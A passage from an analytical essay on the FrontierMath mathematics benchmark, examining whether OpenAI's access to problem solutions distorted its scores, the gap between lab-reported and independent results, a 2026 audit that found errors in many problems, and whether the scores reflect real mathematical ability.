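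Any company can buy access. Epoch AI committed in the pilot's terms to granting it uniformly and never exclusively. If a solution passes, the buyer must tell Epoch and the contributor, and all three share the right to publish it. Contributors can still work on their own problems.

OpenAI was the only buyer of access at the launch, and it was still the only one in November 2026. It can privately test as many solutions as it likes, while anyone without access has to email a solution to Epoch and wait for the result. OpenAI's competitors could remove that advantage by paying for access, but Epoch has not published the price.

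## Did OpenAI's access distort the scores, and were the problems sound?

OpenAI could have used its access to raise its FrontierMath scores by training models on the problems, choosing changes to its models based on how they affected the scores, or picking test conditions that suited its models.

Training on the problems would be the easiest distortion to detect. The model would do much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on those Epoch AI withheld, no matter who ran the test.

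Hill-climbing is harder to detect, because it should also make the model better at similar problems that nobody at the company has seen. The sign of it is a higher score on FrontierMath than the model's results on other hard mathematics tests would predict.

Even without a leak, a company can raise its model's score by giving it more computing time, more attempts or a better scaffold, which is the software around a model that sets its tools and limits. If the company has the problems, it can also try several set-ups and publish the best result. An outside test of the released model would then give a lower score, as happened with both o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini.

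### The gap between OpenAI's scores and Epoch's

When OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had used "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Elliot Glazer of Epoch believed the figure, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the hold-out set.

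The gap for o3-mini was larger. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python, as quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from March 2025. In Epoch's own test, it solved 11%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing time, or a different set of problems (180 from November 2024, versus Epoch's 290 from February 2025). The different problems can't explain the whole gap. Epoch's 11% is about 32 problems out of 290, and even if all 32 were among OpenAI's 180, o3-mini would have scored only 18% on that set.

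Glazer had the model's written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run. In a reply to the forum post, he said it was extremely long and that the model often caught its own errors and backtracked. He also pointed out that OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher level of performance.

BusinessGhana reported that Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. That is close to the lower of OpenAI's two figures, so OpenAI had not hidden the weaker result, but the 25% that made the news came from a set-up its customers couldn't use.

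Later experiments showed how much test conditions alone can change a score. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 on its medium setting scored 25% on the base set with the usual limit on how much text it could process, and 29% with ten times that limit. Over 32 runs, it solved 46% of the problems at least once, but a user couldn't get that score in practice without knowing which of the 32 answers to each problem was right.

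The low scores in Epoch's tests are also evidence that OpenAI did not train o3 on the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the base set, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10% on any reasonable scaffold. This argument is weaker for the December version of o3, which may have differed from the released version.

The 50-problem hold-out set could have tested this more directly, but Epoch doesn't appear to have published the comparison. In March 2025, a FrontierMath contributor noted in the discussion of *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that results for the set didn't seem to be public. Epoch's "private" scores cover all 290 problems that the public can't see, including the ones OpenAI can see, so they aren't results for the hold-out set alone.

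With models scoring around 25%, 50 held-out problems would have been enough to show a gap of roughly 13 points or more. The comparison would have been especially useful for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that solved 14 base-set problems no other system had solved. OpenAI did those runs itself, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Epoch attributed the extra successes to web search, which the other systems in its comparison lacked. That is plausible, but counting how many of the 14 problems were held out would have tested it.

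### The evidence from Tier 4

Epoch did publish such a count for Tier 4, where OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch withholds the other 20. Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice. The model solved six problems each time and eight different problems across the two runs, five of them from the withheld set. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI has.

If GPT-5 Pro had memorised the 28 solutions, it should have solved nearly all of those problems, but it failed on 25 of them. The two runs also had only four solved problems in common, whereas a model repeating memorised answers should solve the same problems each time.

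Eight successes are too few to rule out a small leak. If access made no difference, 3.3 of the eight would be in the held-out group on average, and five or more would be there by chance about 18% of the time. One or two of the three visible successes could have come from contamination. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed its grading of one problem and credited GPT-5 Pro with another correct answer. The success rates on held-out and visible problems then become 30% and 11%, or 25% and 14%, depending on which group that problem belongs to.

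The hold-out test can't rule out hill-climbing. Mathematicians wrote both groups of problems to the same specifications, so a training method that OpenAI chose because it helped with the 28 problems would probably also help with the other 20. The contributor who asked about the hold-out results thought OpenAI was likely to be hill-climbing on FrontierMath, "at least indirectly".

Rivals' scores are better evidence on this point. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came within one problem of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 and matched GPT-5's 29% on the base set, although Google had no access to the solutions. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If OpenAI did gain from hill-climbing, the gain wasn't large enough to keep it ahead, though its scores might have been lower otherwise.

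An OpenAI model has also solved problems whose solutions nobody could have given it in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other systems solved none. Two solutions are too few to rank the systems, but access to an answer key can't explain them.

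### The audit of 2026

By then, an AI-assisted review had turned up a more serious flaw in the test itself, flagging fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this on 11 May 2026 in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review.

The final count of flawed problems was higher. In version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the original 350 (42%) had errors.

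Epoch had badly underestimated the error rate. In November 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20, which they called comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. In October 2025 Epoch AI gave its original estimate as 7%, knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the base set, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. If the true rate in 2024 was already near 42%, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight.

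The nature of the work probably explains most of this. Checking a problem independently can take almost as long as solving it, so a reviewer with less time is likely to follow the writer's argument and may miss the same mistake. One overlooked case or stray factor of two also makes the final number wrong, even when the method is sound. In 2024, no model could solve enough of the problems to help check the answers.

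Public scrutiny didn't reliably catch errors either. The sample problem about powers of 2 and 3, described earlier, contained a formula that made no sense as written. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes spotting this in five minutes, after the problem had been online for four months. The problem's writer admitted the mistake, but had heard that models were getting approximately correct answers, apparently by inferring the intended meaning.

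### How the corrections changed the scores

All scores rose in version 2, and Epoch AI said the rankings were similar. The consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives before-and-after figures for Tier 4, partly from a secondary leaderboard. GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and Google's "AI co-mathematician" from 48% to about 76%.

I doubt the corrections explain all of GPT-5.5's rise. Its earlier score corresponds to 17 of 48 problems, and its later score corresponds to 29 or 30 of the 41 private problems that remained. Epoch corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so the model would have needed to gain credit for essentially all of them and lose none elsewhere. Differences between runs or settings probably contributed.

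Errors in the problems didn't always affect companies equally. When Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, only OpenAI's models scored higher. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both problems, which raised its score by about four percentage points.

OpenAI's models gained points when Epoch corrected wrong official answers, which is further evidence against memorisation. A model trained on OpenAI's copy of the solutions would tend to repeat the official answers, including the wrong ones, and would lose points when Epoch corrected them. Similarly, when the statement of a public sample problem contained an error, several models gave the right answer to the question as written, even though Epoch's different answer was online. A better test would be to count how often OpenAI's models gave the faulty official answers to the problems OpenAI could see, but Epoch doesn't appear to have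 published that count.

The audit also undermines Epoch AI's earlier estimate of how many problems models could solve. In October 2025, Epoch counted 165 of the 290 private base-set problems (57%) as solved by at least one model on at least one run. It estimated that repeated runs of the same models would never solve more than 70%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and the model solved none.

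But the audit found errors in 128 of the 300 base-set problems, leaving 57% sound. That matches the share that models had solved, though this may be partly a coincidence, since a model can be marked right on a faulty problem if it guesses what the writer meant. Still, many of the problems that looked too hard in 2025 probably had errors that kept any correct answer from scoring. Some of the ten that GPT-5 attempted 100 more times may well have been among them.

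OpenAI paid for at least some of the auditing. Epoch AI lists it as a client in 2026 for a "FrontierMath Data Audit", with no amount or description. This is most likely the review that led to version 2, but Epoch doesn't appear to have said so, or to have explained whether OpenAI helped find the errors or approve the corrections. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to pay, since it owns the base set, but it also had an interest in the result, because the corrections would change its own scores. The outcome gives little sign of favouritism, as Anthropic's model scored highest, but Epoch should say who decided which answers were wrong.

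Epoch has since begun auditing other organisations' tests as well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a programme called Benchmark Reviews in October.

### Do the scores measure mathematical ability?

By autumn 2026 the best models scored above 90% on FrontierMath. People had disagreed since the first results about what scores on the benchmark show about mathematical ability.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former olympiad silver medallist, describes its author's alarm at o3's 25% score on FrontierMath. Glazer was alarmed too, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" (International Mathematical Olympiad). But when the author tried o3-mini, which had scored 32%, it couldn't solve a single recent IMO problem. On a Hungarian school competition, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader.

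One question in that competition is whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. Five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved it, but the model repeatedly got even the yes-or-no answer wrong.

The author blamed the requirement for numerical answers. Competitions with this requirement usually test careful calculation by familiar methods, while proofs more often need a new idea. The author had helped choose problems for such competitions and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. If a model's score rose from 30% to 60%, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had become a better mathematician or had only solved more of the routine problems.

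The writer of the faulty sample problem broadly agreed. FrontierMath problems varied greatly in how easily a solver could guess the answer, and in whether they needed deep or broad knowledge. This writer had considered it critical to make answers hard to guess, but Daniel Litt, another contributor, had admitted that he hadn't fully taken in that requirement. But the writer found the grasshopper problem easy and standard, so the model's failure on it didn't show that the model could only do routine work.

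Glazer replied that the author had used the ordinary chat version of o3-mini, while OpenAI's high-scoring run gave the model far more time to find and fix mistakes. The author accepted this as an important correction but still wanted results on a public competition. Glazer conceded that secrecy made the scores hard to explain and wondered whether it was worth the trouble. He suggested collecting perhaps 30 new problems a month, testing every model on them at once and then publishing them.

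In a competition at MIT, about 40 strong undergraduates and experts attempted 23 base-set problems. The average score was 19%, and together they solved 35% of the problems, according to Digital Applied. The best models now score far higher, but the competition doesn't show what specialists could do with several days for each problem.

The objection about proofs has weakened somewhat since 2025. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven of ten research-level questions right in First Proof, a test in which people grade written proofs. Leading models scored higher on Tier 4 the same month, at 78% to 88%, but with only ten questions in First Proof, the difference could easily be due to chance.

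GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős looks like a much bigger drop, but the change of format can't be the main reason for it. Nobody had solved any of those 68 problems, whereas the writer of a FrontierMath problem always had a solution to it.

In that test, Epoch required proofs in Lean, as Kevin Buzzard had urged in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that having people check written proofs takes too much labour at scale. Lean removes the risk of a wrong official answer, but someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Epoch used AI to translate 18 of the 68 problems and warned that errors might remain.
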